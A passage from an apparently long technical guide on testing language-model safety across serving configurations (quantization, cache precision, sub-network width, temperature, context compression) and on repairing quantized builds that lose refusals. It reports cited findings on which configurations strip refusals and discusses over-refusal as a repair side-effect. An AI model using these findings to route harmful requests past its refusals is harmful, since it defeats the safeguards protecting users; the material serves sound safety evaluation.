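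A narrow sub-network most resembles a pruned model when a developer has trained ordinary skills at every width but safety only at the widest. The resemblance is in refusal, because the sub-network was never trained to refuse without the missing neurons. It would still write fluently and do well on ordinary benchmarks, so the safety problem would be harder to notice than in a visibly damaged model.

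Some developers make a finished model nested by training it further. *ShellElastic* cites Flextron and Nemotron Elastic as examples. This process is closer to pruning and distillation, so the low refusal rates of the distilled Llama models are more relevant to it. For a model whose developer trained every width for safety, pruning results show that refusal can fail separately from other skills, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will.

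### Testing the widths

The tester should first find out which widths the developer trained, which of them the safety training used, and which users can select. A slice needs no separate safety test if it only drafts tokens that the full model verifies exactly. If the software changes width during a conversation, the tester has to run the model with switching active, as with a layer-skipping router.

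Testing should start with the widest, narrowest and default models, using the same harmful requests and harmless lookalikes for each. If the default is also the widest or narrowest, the third model can be one of middle width. Testing should then cover the remaining trained widths, since there are usually only a few and the safest one may not be at either end.

Smaller models are often worse at everything, so a low refusal rate in a narrow slice does not by itself show that safety training failed to affect it. A developer can check by testing each width before and after safety training. Suppose both widths refuse 10% of harmful requests before training, and afterward the full model refuses 95% and the narrow slice 60%. The slice's refusal rate rose 50 points, which is 59% of the full model's 85-point gain. If the slice also began refusing many harmless requests, the true benefit is smaller.

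Mixed widths need more selective testing. *MatFormer* recommends mixtures in which layers never get narrower with depth and the widths change as little as possible. With four widths and 32 layers, only 6,545 combinations never get narrower, and 93 of those widen just once, from one trained width to the next. A careful operator is most likely to use these 93, and a tester can sample them by choosing some that widen early in the network, some in the middle and some late.

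Picking a width for each layer at random would be a poor test. The choices average out over 32 layers, so about 95% of random mixtures would use between 35% and 59% of the feed-forward neurons. Almost none would be narrow throughout the middle of the network. If users can set the widths, the tester should construct some unusual mixtures.

| Mixture for a 32-layer model | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
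| One trained width in layers 1–16, the next one up in layers 17–32 | Follows *MatFormer*'s advice |
| Narrowest in layers 11–22, full width elsewhere | Removes most of the middle feed-forward neurons, which may matter most for refusal |
| Full width in layers 11–22, narrowest elsewhere | Shows whether the middle layers are enough to preserve refusal |
| Narrowest and full width in alternating layers | Differs greatly from anything in training |

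If the software accepts widths between the trained ones, as in *MatMamba*, the tester should try at least one width in each gap. The tester should use new prompts to retest any mixture that gives more harmful answers than its neighbors.

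## Choosing which combinations of settings to test

Effort, precision, width and depth combine into far more configurations than anyone can test one by one, and several controls that testers often leave at their defaults add still more. A tester has to find out which combinations users can reach, choose some of them to test, and work out what passing those tests implies about the rest.

### Listing what users can reach

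The list starts with the ways people get to the model, such as an app, a paid API or a downloadable file. For each one, the tester writes down every control's available values, its default, and anything the software changes automatically. Some combinations won't exist, which shortens the list. For example, a company might offer its 4-bit build only at low effort.

Each quantized build needs to be tested separately, because two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared two 4-bit builds of a model with the original. The plain 4-bit build gave deceptive answers 11 percentage points more often than the original and fulfilled unsafe requests 4.3 points more often. The AWQ build gave deceptive answers only 2.7 points more often than the original and fulfilled unsafe requests 3.7 points less often.

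Operators round the cache as well as the weights. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as a model writes, and it can take up a great deal of memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 30.3% of the harmful requests it had previously refused when the cache used one 8-bit format, and 7.1% when it used another. These figures count only lost refusals, so they are not paired shifts. No single cache precision was safe for all eleven models. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

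The precision of the weights and the cache can also change together without the build's name showing it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 88.9% for the 16-bit model, 89.7% for the 8-bit build and 88.5% for the 4-bit build, with nearly constant compliance on harmless requests. These results are reassuring for those three builds, but in the report's benchmark runs the 8-bit build used an 8-bit cache and the 4-bit build used a 16-bit cache. Someone who runs the 4-bit weights with an 8-bit cache may therefore be using a combination that nobody tested.

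The serving software belongs on the list too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights in six programs at the same precision. Jailbreak success against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 points across the programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. They traced some of the largest differences in mathematics scores to hidden defaults. One program, Ollama, added an extra start-of-text token and penalized repeated words, and switching off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's mathematics score by 11.7 points. They did not trace the jailbreak difference this way, but a tester can still check for such defaults before attributing a difference to the weights.

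### Compressed requests

Context compression shortens a long input before the model reads it. In one form, a separate network called an encoder turns the text into a short series of vectors, which the model reads instead of the words. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether models still refuse a harmful request that reaches them only as vectors. They used the encoders ICAE, which produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC, which produces more for longer texts. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused, on 156 of Nguyen and Lin's own prompts and on HarmBench.

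| Model and encoder | Own prompts, as text | Own prompts, compressed | HarmBench, as text | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 47.5% |

Refusals fell in every comparison. Nguyen and Lin attribute this to the encoders' training, which rewards them for preserving a text's meaning and not for triggering refusals. In the two ICAE models, compressed harmful requests produced activations that no longer pointed along the refusal direction.

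The study counted refusals rather than harmful answers, so a reply that misread the request would count against the model even if it was useless. The models also rarely refused harmless prompts in either form, which makes it hard to tell whether they had become worse at recognizing harm or just more willing to answer.

The bigger limitation is that the experiments compressed the entire request. Most such systems compress long documents but leave the user's question as ordinary text, so the loss of safety behavior on typed requests may be much smaller. A tester of such a product should try a typed harmful request alongside a compressed harmless document, then move the harmful request into the document, and repeat both tests without compression for comparison.

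### Temperature and precision together

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before turning scores into probabilities, and at zero it always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the first token alone determines whether a model refuses, and at temperature 1 the model refuses one harmful prompt 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. At 0.7 those rates become 96% and 36%, and at zero they become 100% and 0%. Lowering the temperature makes the model safer on the first prompt and less safe on the second, so the average effect on safety depends on the mix of prompts.

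That may be why results differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example of a safe reply at the default temperature of 0.9 and an unsafe one at 0.7, although a single pair of replies could differ by chance.

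Temperature has a clearer effect on consistency. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures. The five replies to a prompt received different labels on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of this disagreement came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the majority label of the five on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Yet average compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent.

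In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at combinations of three precisions and six temperatures, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, though average attack success changed only modestly.

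They also asked whether the two controls make each other worse. With u as the unsafe-response rate, the usual measure of this is the interaction:

u(4-bit, hot) − u(4-bit, cool) − u(16-bit, hot) + u(16-bit, cool).

Suppose the 16-bit model gives harmful answers 4% of the time at low temperature and 6% at high temperature, and the 4-bit version gives them 7% of the time at low temperature. If the effects add, the 4-bit version's rate at high temperature will be 9%. A rate of 12% would be an interaction of +3 points. Prasad and Pal's index of compounding ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

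If that held for every pair of controls, testers could change one control at a time and add up the damage from each to get a cautious estimate for any combination. I would not rely on this yet, because the index was sometimes positive and the study covers only two controls. All its 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all its 4-bit builds used AWQ, so the number of bits and the quantization method changed together.

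### Why the extremes are not enough

Testing only the highest and lowest value of each control would find the worst configuration if the unsafe-response rate never peaked between those values, whatever the other settings were. Moving any control to at least one of its ends would then never make the model safer, so the worst configuration would be a corner, with every control at its highest or lowest value.

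Testing only the lowest and highest settings can miss a peak in the middle. If a model gives harmful answers 4% of the time at low effort, 12% at medium and 5% at high, it would pass a 10% limit at both ends but fail at medium. In looped models, safety does not always change steadily with depth. Quantized builds have no well-defined middle, because the safety of two builds with the same number of bits can shift in opposite directions.

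Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much testing only the extremes can miss, though for accuracy and not safety. They asked models questions about images, blurring or otherwise damaging the image and adding typing errors to the question. They ran all 400 combinations of damage for each question. Among questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each kind of damage alone and under the 25 most severe combinations, 11 to 14% failed under at least one other combination. In one case, slight blur and moderate typing errors were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from "Black" to "Brown".

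For questions that had passed all the single-setting tests, under 0.6% of the individual combinations failed, a rate low enough that an average would have hidden the problem. When the researchers reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so most were not random.

### Ways to choose

A product with five effort levels, four precisions, three temperatures and two widths has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 configurations. Only a full factorial design tests every one of them directly, but it doesn't cover any control the testers left off the list.

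A pairwise covering array, which includes every pair of values from different controls at least once, is much smaller. The mathematician Charles Colbourn gives a lower bound on its size, found by multiplying the numbers of values for the two controls that have the most. Here the bound is 5 × 4 = 20, and this array meets it. Each cell is one configuration and gives its temperature and width.

| Effort | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Q4_K_M |
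|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, full | 0.7, narrow | 1.0, full | 0, narrow |
| Low | 0.7, narrow | 1.0, full | 0, narrow | 0.7, full |
| Medium | 1.0, full | 0, narrow | 0.7, full | 1.0, narrow |
| High | 0, narrow | 0.7, full | 1.0, narrow | 0, full |
| Max | 0.7, full | 1.0, narrow | 0, full | 0.7, narrow |

If the real product doesn't allow a combination of settings, the tester can't just delete it from the test array, because it may be the only test that covers some other pair of settings. The tester needs to rebuild the array without that combination so that it still covers every pair the product allows.

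The case for testing pairs of settings comes from ordinary software. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe a NASA application in which a single value triggered 67% of failures, and a single value or a pair of values triggered 93%. They also warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40% of bugs or more. Their *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to measure which combinations a set of tests covers. By that measure, the array above covers all 71 pairs but only 80 of the 154 possible triples.

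Pairwise testing suits safety less well than it suits software bugs. A faulty line of code fails whenever its two conditions hold, so one test of the pair exposes it, but an unsafe-response rate can also depend on all the other settings. Low effort and a 4-bit build might together add 8 points of harmful answers, but the array tests that pair at only one temperature and one width. If that width is narrow and happens to make the model refuse everything, the test misses the problem. With 25 tests per question, Wan and Wang found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions using pairwise arrays, and 65 to 68% by starting with the most severe combinations. Pairwise testing therefore doesn't replace testing the corners, and a careful tester with a small budget would include some of both.

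Sampling by usage means drawing configurations at random in proportion to real traffic. This directly estimates average behavior across that traffic, but it yields little data on rare configurations. If 1% of requests reach a low-effort configuration that answers 40% of them harmfully, a sample of 700 will contain about seven such requests and perhaps three harmful answers. The tester can instead set a minimum number of prompts for each configuration and weight the results by traffic, which estimates the same average with more data on the rare configurations.

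Adaptive search runs more of its tests wherever early results look bad. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had made other models fail, and 25 tests in that order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions. A tester with results for an older model could rank combinations the same way.

| Design | Configurations in the example | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
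| Full factorial | 120 | A claim about every listed configuration | Controls not on the list |
| Corners only | 16 | The same claim, if no control has a peak in the middle | Any peak in the middle |
| Pairwise array | 20 | A claim about those 20 | Effects of three or more settings, and effects that another setting hides |
| Usage sample | Depends on traffic | The average claim | Rare configurations, and users who switch |
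| Adaptive search | All, then fewer | Little, since its strength is finding failures | Failures that look mild at first |

### When every configuration must pass

Suppose the tester wants to claim that all 20 configurations in the array stay within 5 points of a reference at medium effort, 16 bits, temperature 0.7 and full width. In an intersection-union test, the tester runs each equivalence test at the ordinary 5% level and makes the claim only if every one passes. The tester doesn't need the usual correction for running many tests, which guards against the added chances of a false result. If even one configuration truly lies outside the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance that all 20 pass is also at most 5%.

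The exemption doesn't apply if the tester drops the configurations that fail and certifies the rest, because each bad configuration then has its own chance of being certified by mistake. If 20 configurations are exactly at the margin and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Certifying only those that pass therefore requires a correction, such as dividing the 5% level by 20. A correction is also needed to claim that a configuration differs from the reference if it was picked as the worst after testing.

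The price of demanding 20 passes is power. If every configuration is truly equivalent and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance that all 20 pass is

0.80²⁰ = 0.012,

or about 1%. A perfectly good product would nearly always fail. To get back to 80% overall, each test needs a power of 0.80^(1/20), or 98.9%. The sample-size formula from the single comparison, at 10% churn and a 5-point margin, then gives

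N = (1.645 + 2.54)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 700 prompts

for each configuration, about double the 343 that one comparison needs. With the reference, that is 14,700 replies. The full factorial needs about 900 prompts per configuration, or roughly 108,000 replies, so most of its extra cost comes from the number of configurations and not from the stricter standard.

The tests are correlated because every configuration answers the same prompts and is compared with the same reference replies, but these power figures assume independence. If the reference does unusually well on this set of prompts, all 20 configurations look worse together. This correlation does not affect the 5% guarantee, but it changes the power. With a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons, the chance that all 20 pass is about 9% at 343 prompts instead of 1%, and about 87% at 700. Assuming independence therefore gives a cautious estimate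 of power here, though the calculation is still optimistic in assuming that the true shifts are all zero.

### Failures too rare to count

Some harmful answers are serious enough that a rate of 1% would be unacceptable. A test with no failures does not show a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 trials gives

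p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%,

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The bound applies to whatever the tester sampled. If the 300 trials are 15 prompts in each of 20 configurations, they bound the average failure rate across the 20. For any one configuration, 15 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 18%. Ten replies to each of 30 prompts also don't count as 300 trials if the question is how the model treats new prompts.

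Requiring zero failures is also very strict. A configuration with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but the chance that 20 such configurations all do so is only 0.25%. Running more trials and allowing a few failures would make the test less likely to reject a good product.

At such low rates, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) studied whether a model's refusals change when a server processes several requests together, as most servers do. Across three small models, automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes, but manual review found only 17 to be genuine, which put the rate of genuine changes at about 0.16%. Most of the others were still refusals, just worded differently. A person should therefore read every flagged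 reply. This won't catch failures the judge misses, so the bound on the true rate has to allow for them. If the judge catches 80% of failures, no flags in 300 trials bounds the true rate at about 1.2% rather than 1%.

Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the server. The test found no overall effect, but it could detect only shifts of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 replies that changed, 28 changed in the unsafe direction. There can be a worrying pattern among rare cases even when the average shows no effect, so those cases need to be counted separately.

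### Screening before full tests

Screening gives every configuration a small test, then gives a large test only to those that look bad. Suppose 119 of the 120 configurations give harmful answers 5% of the time and one does so 15% of the time. The tester runs 50 prompts on each, 6,000 replies in all, and keeps any configuration with at least four harmful answers. The bad configuration has a 95% chance of being kept, and about 29 of the others will be kept too. Running 700 new prompts on each of these roughly 30 configurations takes about 21,000 replies. The total is then about 27,000, compared with 84,000 for giving all 120 the large test.

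Screening reduces the amount of testing only if the aim is to find large failures. A configuration that gives harmful answers 8% of the time would reach the full test only 57% of the time. A configuration that gives three harmful answers in 50 could still have a true rate of nearly 15%, so the configurations that the screen sets aside have not been shown to be safe.

Borderline prompts make a screen more sensitive. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied social bias in 50 quantized models and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change after quantization as confident ones. A tester can find borderline prompts by running the reference repeatedly, as Kübler and colleagues did. The results are suitable for ranking configurations but not for checking a limit.

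Measures that take less work than a full safety test can help with the ranking. One is how often batching changes a model's output at all, which can be counted without a judge. Across 15 models, Kadadekar found a correlation of 0.91 between this rate and how often batching changed a safety label. With only 15 models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.65, and a pattern across models may not hold across the settings of one model. For quantized builds, the refusal-wording screen can serve the same purpose, but it still needs testing on new data. Honesty needs a separate screen because the two 4-bit builds in *Jagged Robustness* moved in opposite directions on unsafe requests, while both became more deceptive.

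### What to retest after an update

The list of configurations also shows how far the effects of a change can reach.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | The reference and every configuration in the plan |
| One replaced quantized file | Every configuration that uses it: 30 of the 120, or 5 of the 20 in the array |
| A new effort level | The 24 configurations it creates, or at least 4 more in a pairwise plan |
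| New serving software, or a new default in it | The reference and every configuration that runs on it |
| A new judge | No new replies, but new labels for all the stored ones |

Fine-tuning ranks first because it can change a model's behavior in every configuration, even if nobody meant to alter its safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that training on new material made models less safe, while training on a model's own answers reduced safety far less.

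A tester who replaces one file can keep the old reference run if the rest of the setup is unchanged, but new serving software usually requires a new run because both sides of a comparison should run in the same program. With a hosted model, the tester may not know that anything has changed, so Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important evaluations and treating each result as valid only for the date of the test.

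Between full tests, a tester can run a small fixed set of borderline prompts after every update, including minor ones. If more prompts change outcome between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version, the tester should run a full test. The fixed set should stay out of the developer's training data, and the full test should use different prompts, because a model can learn to pass specific prompts without becoming safer.

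## Repairing or withdrawing a setting that fails

When a setting fails its safety test, an operator should usually confirm the failure first, then look for another build or setting that costs about the same. If there isn't one, the operator can try to repair the setting, add safeguards around it or stop offering it. If the failure could cause serious harm, the operator should switch the setting off before doing any of this.

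Confirming a failure takes a few hundred new prompts and can save the work of repairing a setting that failed only by chance. When Kaya retested Qwen3-4B on new prompts, most of its apparent rise in harmful compliance disappeared.

Replacing a failing setting with another is often the easiest real fix. For example, an operator could replace a failing AWQ or GPTQ build with a Q4_K_M build. In Kadadekar's tests, the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds lost far more refusals than any Q4_K_M build, according to a judge's labels. The replacement still needs its own test. An operator can also replace early exit with self-speculative decoding, or a narrow sub-network with the next width up.

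### When the quantization process caused the failure

Switching makes particular sense when the fault comes from how the build was made. *Q-resafe* tested builds of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, including some that were trained further during quantization. A 4-bit Llama build of this kind, made with AQLM, gave harmful answers to 18.5% of requests after training on ordinary chat text and 77.4% after training on ten harmful examples. The same ten examples raised the unquantized model's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, so training caused much of the damage. The AQLM build trained on ordinary text was also almost as unsafe at 8 bits (17.1%) as at 4. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no significant shift, so this result also points to the training.

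AWQ, which involves no extra training, raised the Llama model's harmful-answer rate by about 17 points, from 25.1% for the original to 42.4% for the 4-bit build, when both were tested with sampling settings changed to draw out harmful answers. That is a serious loss, but the study's most striking comparison exaggerates it by setting the 42.4% against the 0.3% that the original scored without those changes.

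### Four repairs for quantized models

If no substitute passes, the operator can try a repair. *Q-resafe* retrains part of a finished build, while Wee and colleagues change what the quantization method optimizes. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to undo damage from earlier fine-tuning. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the original model to withstand small changes to its weights. The table gives one main result for each.

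| Repair | Model and format | Safety measure | Before | After | Original model | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q-resafe* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit | Harmful answers | 16.9–42.5% in three builds | 1.8% | 0.3% | AlpacaEval: 63.9–67.2%, then 69.7% |
| Wee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights and activations | SafetyBench accuracy (higher is better) | 57.5% | 60.1% | 62.6% | 11 tasks: 65.3%, then 65.5% |
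| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data with 5% harmful examples, 8-bit weights and activations | Harmful answers | 40.4% | 7.9% | 0% | MMLU: 48.0%, then 47.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 4-bit weights | Harmful answers | 21.0% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 11 tasks: 65.3%, then 63.0% |

None of the four studies measured false refusals. The rows cannot be compared because the tests and the kinds of damage differ. Repairs for other controls, such as SafeDepth's router training and layer-wise training for image encoders, need the same checks.

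### Patching a finished build

*Q-resafe* starts by giving the same prompts to the original model and the failing build. It treats the original's reply as the better one and trains the build with DPO to prefer it. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log [Q(y_w)/Q₀(y_w)] − β log [Q(y_l)/Q₀(y_l)]),

where y_w is the original's reply, y_l is the failing build's reply, and Q₀ and Q are the probabilities that the build gives to a reply before and after patching. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls as the patched build becomes more likely to write what the original wrote and less likely to write what the failing build wrote.

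The method updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. To score each weight, it multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss (how much the loss responds to a small change in that weight) and takes the absolute value. By default it updates the top 60% and repeats the scoring during training. It then rounds the changes to the build's format, so a 4-bit build stays at 4 bits.

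Selecting weights mostly saves time. Updating all the weights took 2.1 GPU hours and gave a harmful-answer rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.2 hours and 1.8% for updating only the top 60%. Ordinary DPO without the selection was about as safe. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from training on the original model's replies, which an operator can do without this method.

A second version skips the training and keeps the important weights at 16 bits while rounding the rest to 4. It brought the AWQ build's 42.4% down to 25.0%, level with the original under the same sampling settings. But if a share f of the weights stays at 16 bits, the average is

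16f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 12f bits per weight.

If the share is above one third, the "4-bit" build is larger than an 8-bit one. At the default share of 60%, the build would average 11.2 bits per weight, and the Llama model would take about 8.8 GB, compared with the 6.5 GB that the study lists for its repaired 8-bit build.

The training method also worked in other formats, but less completely. It lowered harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.5% in NF4, from 35.2% to 6.0% in FP4 and from 19.2% to 5.2% in the 8-bit format LLM.int8(). The researchers applied the method separately to each format, so the results do not show that a patched build would stay safe after conversion to another. On Gemma, the rate of harmful answers with the method was 10.1%, close to the original model's 9.2%. Both models are old, and evidence for newer ones is missing.

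The work covered here also includes no independent replication of the patch. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, from another group, supports part of the idea. It scores each weight by its importance for safety minus a multiple of its importance for general ability, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, and reports smaller safety losses. This is evidence for protecting selected weights, which takes the extra memory described above, but not for the DPO patch. Wee and colleagues criticize the patch for needing extra data but did not include it in their main comparison.

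### Pushing a build away from the base model

Standard quantization tries to make a build's outputs match those of the safety-trained model. Wee and colleagues add a term that rewards the build for differing from the base model:

loss = D(p_tuned ‖ p_build) − α D(p_base ‖ p_build).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and α is 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the safety-trained and base models differ most. The weights stay fixed while the program adjusts scaling and rotation matrices that it applies before rounding. The adjustment took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 22 for the same method without the added term.

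The method is convenient because it needs only 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. But on such text the two models may differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

The added term could also increase false refusals. Wee and colleagues argue that an unfiltered version of their loss is lowest when the build matches the safety-trained model exactly, but subtracting the second term moves the minimum past that point. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and a harmless request gets a refusal 1% of the time from the base model and 5% from the safety-trained one. The loss is then lowest when the build refuses with probability

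(0.05 − 0.75 × 0.01) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.17.

The build would refuse this harmless request more than three times as often as the model it is supposed to copy. The matrices can't change every output this freely, so the real effect may be much smaller, but the possibility is a good reason to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The reported safety gain is modest, and the evidence for it comes mainly from SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that failed to detect the removal of refusals from a Llama model. The gain was 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. Even the largest gain may be partly luck, because α was chosen as the best of five values on the same benchmark. The gain was 0.6 points with α at 0.5 and 1.5 points with α at 1.0. Wee and colleagues also report that their Qwen2-7B build resisted harmful requests better than the other quantized builds,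 which is more relevant evidence.

### Undoing fine-tuning damage during quantization

Tan and colleagues address a different failure, in which someone fine-tunes a safe model on new data and it stops refusing. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original safe model to separate its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with a loss that depends on the kind of prompt:

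harmless prompt: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful prompt: λ log(1 + exp(−(w · ĥ + b))).

W and h are a layer's weights and activations, the hats mark their rounded versions, w and b define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the weight of the safety goal. The first loss keeps the layer's output the same on harmless prompts. The second pushes activations on harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model refused. The program learns only how to scale the numbers and limit their range before rounding. It uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and a model with 7 billion weights takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

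The repair worked on three models. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it lowered harmful answers from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, while accuracy fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. The harmful prompts used for the repair came from a different set than the test prompts, so the improvement extended to requests that were not used in the repair.

The repair worked less well with fewer bits. With 10% harmful data, the repaired Llama model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time with 8-bit weights and activations, and 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With both at 4 bits, the rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the replies became incoherent, so Tan and colleagues disregard that low rate. They did not test the method on an original model that becomes unsafe only when quantized, the case most operators of quantized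 builds will face.

### Training a model to tolerate small weight changes

Liu and colleagues try to prevent the failure before quantization. They give a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization, which measures the loss at slightly altered weights instead of calculating its gradient. Each estimate is

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v,

where f is the loss on safety examples, θ is the weights, v is a random direction and β is the size of the change. If the loss is higher at θ + βv than at θ − βv, the program moves the weights away from v. Over many estimates, this lowers the average loss in the area around the current weights, so a small rounding error should do less harm.

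Ordinary safety training accounted for most of the improvement. It lowered the 4-bit Llama build's harmful-answer rate from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the new method's zeroth-order steps then lowered it to 6.7%. These rates are consistent with 63, 27 and 20 harmful answers out of 300, which would mean the zeroth-order steps eliminated seven.

Even that small gain may be random variation. Before the weights were rounded, the extra steps left the harmful-answer rate unchanged and moved perplexity only from 9.4069 to 9.4067, so they hardly altered the model. They also made no difference when a moderate amount of random noise was added to the weights, although the method trains against this kind of disturbance. A version that updated only the most sensitive layers left the 4-bit build's rate at 9.0%, but lowered the rate from 14.7% to 12.3% when activations were also at 4 bits. In the method's favor,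 Liu and colleagues found that ten zeroth-order steps reduced harmful answers more than ten extra steps of ordinary training did.

The second model, Qwen2-7B, was a poor test of repair because rounding its weights to 4 bits had not made it less safe. When its activations were also rounded to 4 bits, it stopped writing coherent replies. One classifier found no harmful content in those replies, another flagged 72% of them as unsafe, and a search for refusal phrases counted all of them as compliant. A tester should check that a repaired build still writes coherent replies before trusting any safety score.

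### Repairs that make a model refuse more of everything

A repair can also lower the rate of harmful answers by making the model refuse more often in general. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that other developers had trained further for safety. Both gave only safe replies to harmful requests stated in one piece. But false refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

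The four repair studies could have missed a change like this, because benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and MMLU contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The risk probably differs between methods. *Q-resafe* uses the original model's replies as its training target, so adding such requests to its prompts would teach the build to answer the ones the original answers. Tan and colleagues' classifiers learn what is harmless from ordinary instructions, so they may classify these requests as harmful.

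A tester should give the original, failing and repaired builds the same harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful, none of them used in the repair. If the harmless requests come from XSTest, the tester should leave out its 200 unsafe prompts, which Xu and colleagues wrongly describe as safe.

### Choosing between a repaired 4-bit build and an 8-bit build

Suppose an operator wants to run a model on laptops with 8 GB of free memory, and the 4-bit build has failed. The file sizes below are from *Q-resafe* for Llama-2-7B, and the safety rates are invented. The operator has tested every build on 700 harmful requests and 700 harmless lookalikes and allows an increase of 5 points over the original on each measure.

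| Build | Memory | Unsafe responses | False refusals | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 12.6 GB | 4% | 8% | 3.16 |
| 4-bit, unrepaired | 3.5 GB | 14% | 7% | 2.56 |
| 4-bit, repaired | 3.5 GB | 3% | 21% | 2.69 |
| 8-bit | 6.5 GB | 5% | 8% | 3.05 |

The repaired build gives the fewest unsafe responses, but it fails on false refusals because its rate is 13 points above the original build's. If every reply that is not harmful counts as a refusal, the repaired build is only slightly better than the unrepaired one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the repair mostly made the model more likely to refuse.

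The 8-bit build passes both tests. At 10% churn, the upper limit on its increase in unsafe responses is

1 + 1.645 × √(0.10/700) × 100 ≈ 3 points,

and the limit for false refusals is about 2 points. It also fits in memory, with 1.5 GB left for the cache and the rest of the program.

The operator should also consider how many requests each error affects. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful and 5,000 are harmless but sound dangerous. The repaired build would give 30 harmful answers and 1,050 false refusals, and the 8-bit build would give 50 and 400. The repaired build would therefore prevent 20 harmful answers but add 650 false refusals. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they were mostly rude jokes.

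On these numbers, the 8-bit build is the better choice for most products, but it would not fit on a device with 6 GB free. For that device, the operator could repeat the repair with training data that includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, add safeguards outside the model, or not offer the model.

### Outside safeguards and withdrawal

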